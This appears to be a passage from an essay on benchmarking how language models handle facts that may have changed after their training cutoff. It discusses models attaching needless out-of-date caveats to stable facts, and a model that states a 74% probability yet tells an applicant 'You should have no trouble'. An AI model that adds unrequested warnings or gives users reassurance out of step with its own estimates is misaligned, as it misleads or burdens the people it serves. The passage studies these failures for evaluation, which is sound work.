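The Brier score doesn't measure how a model words an ordinary answer, so caveats have to be counted separately. A caveat can be justified even if the pattern turned out to hold, since a change may have been likely enough to warrant a warning. A simple way to measure needless caveats is to add perhaps 50 questions about things that practically never change, such as arithmetic and melting points, and count how many answers warn that the information may be out of date. A model that attaches a warning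 to everything would catch all 26 changes but fail all 50 of these questions.

The tester can then compare the model's stated probabilities with its ordinary answers. When asked directly, a model might say that a bank's criteria have a 74% chance of still holding, yet tell an applicant "You should have no trouble." Forecasting benchmarks can't detect this mismatch, because they always ask for the probability.

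### What existing benchmarks leave out

None of the benchmarks discussed so far does all of this. Elbadry and colleagues measured how well various methods told changed items from unchanged ones after the cutoff, but they tested only single facts. ChronoCulture includes both stable and shifting patterns, but they date from before the cutoff. *Asking For An Old Friend* has the problems most like an ordinary user's questions, because they don't mention that the law has changed. But all of them involve a change, so the benchmark can't measure needless hedging.

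The main obstacle to a full test is the work of measuring hundreds of patterns twice. Published results would also enter the training data of later models, so each generation of models would need new measurements. A tester could save money by using figures that statistical agencies, central banks and polling organizations already publish regularly, such as default rates and answers to repeated survey questions. These figures would cover base rates well but relationships poorly, because few organizations measure relationships regularly.
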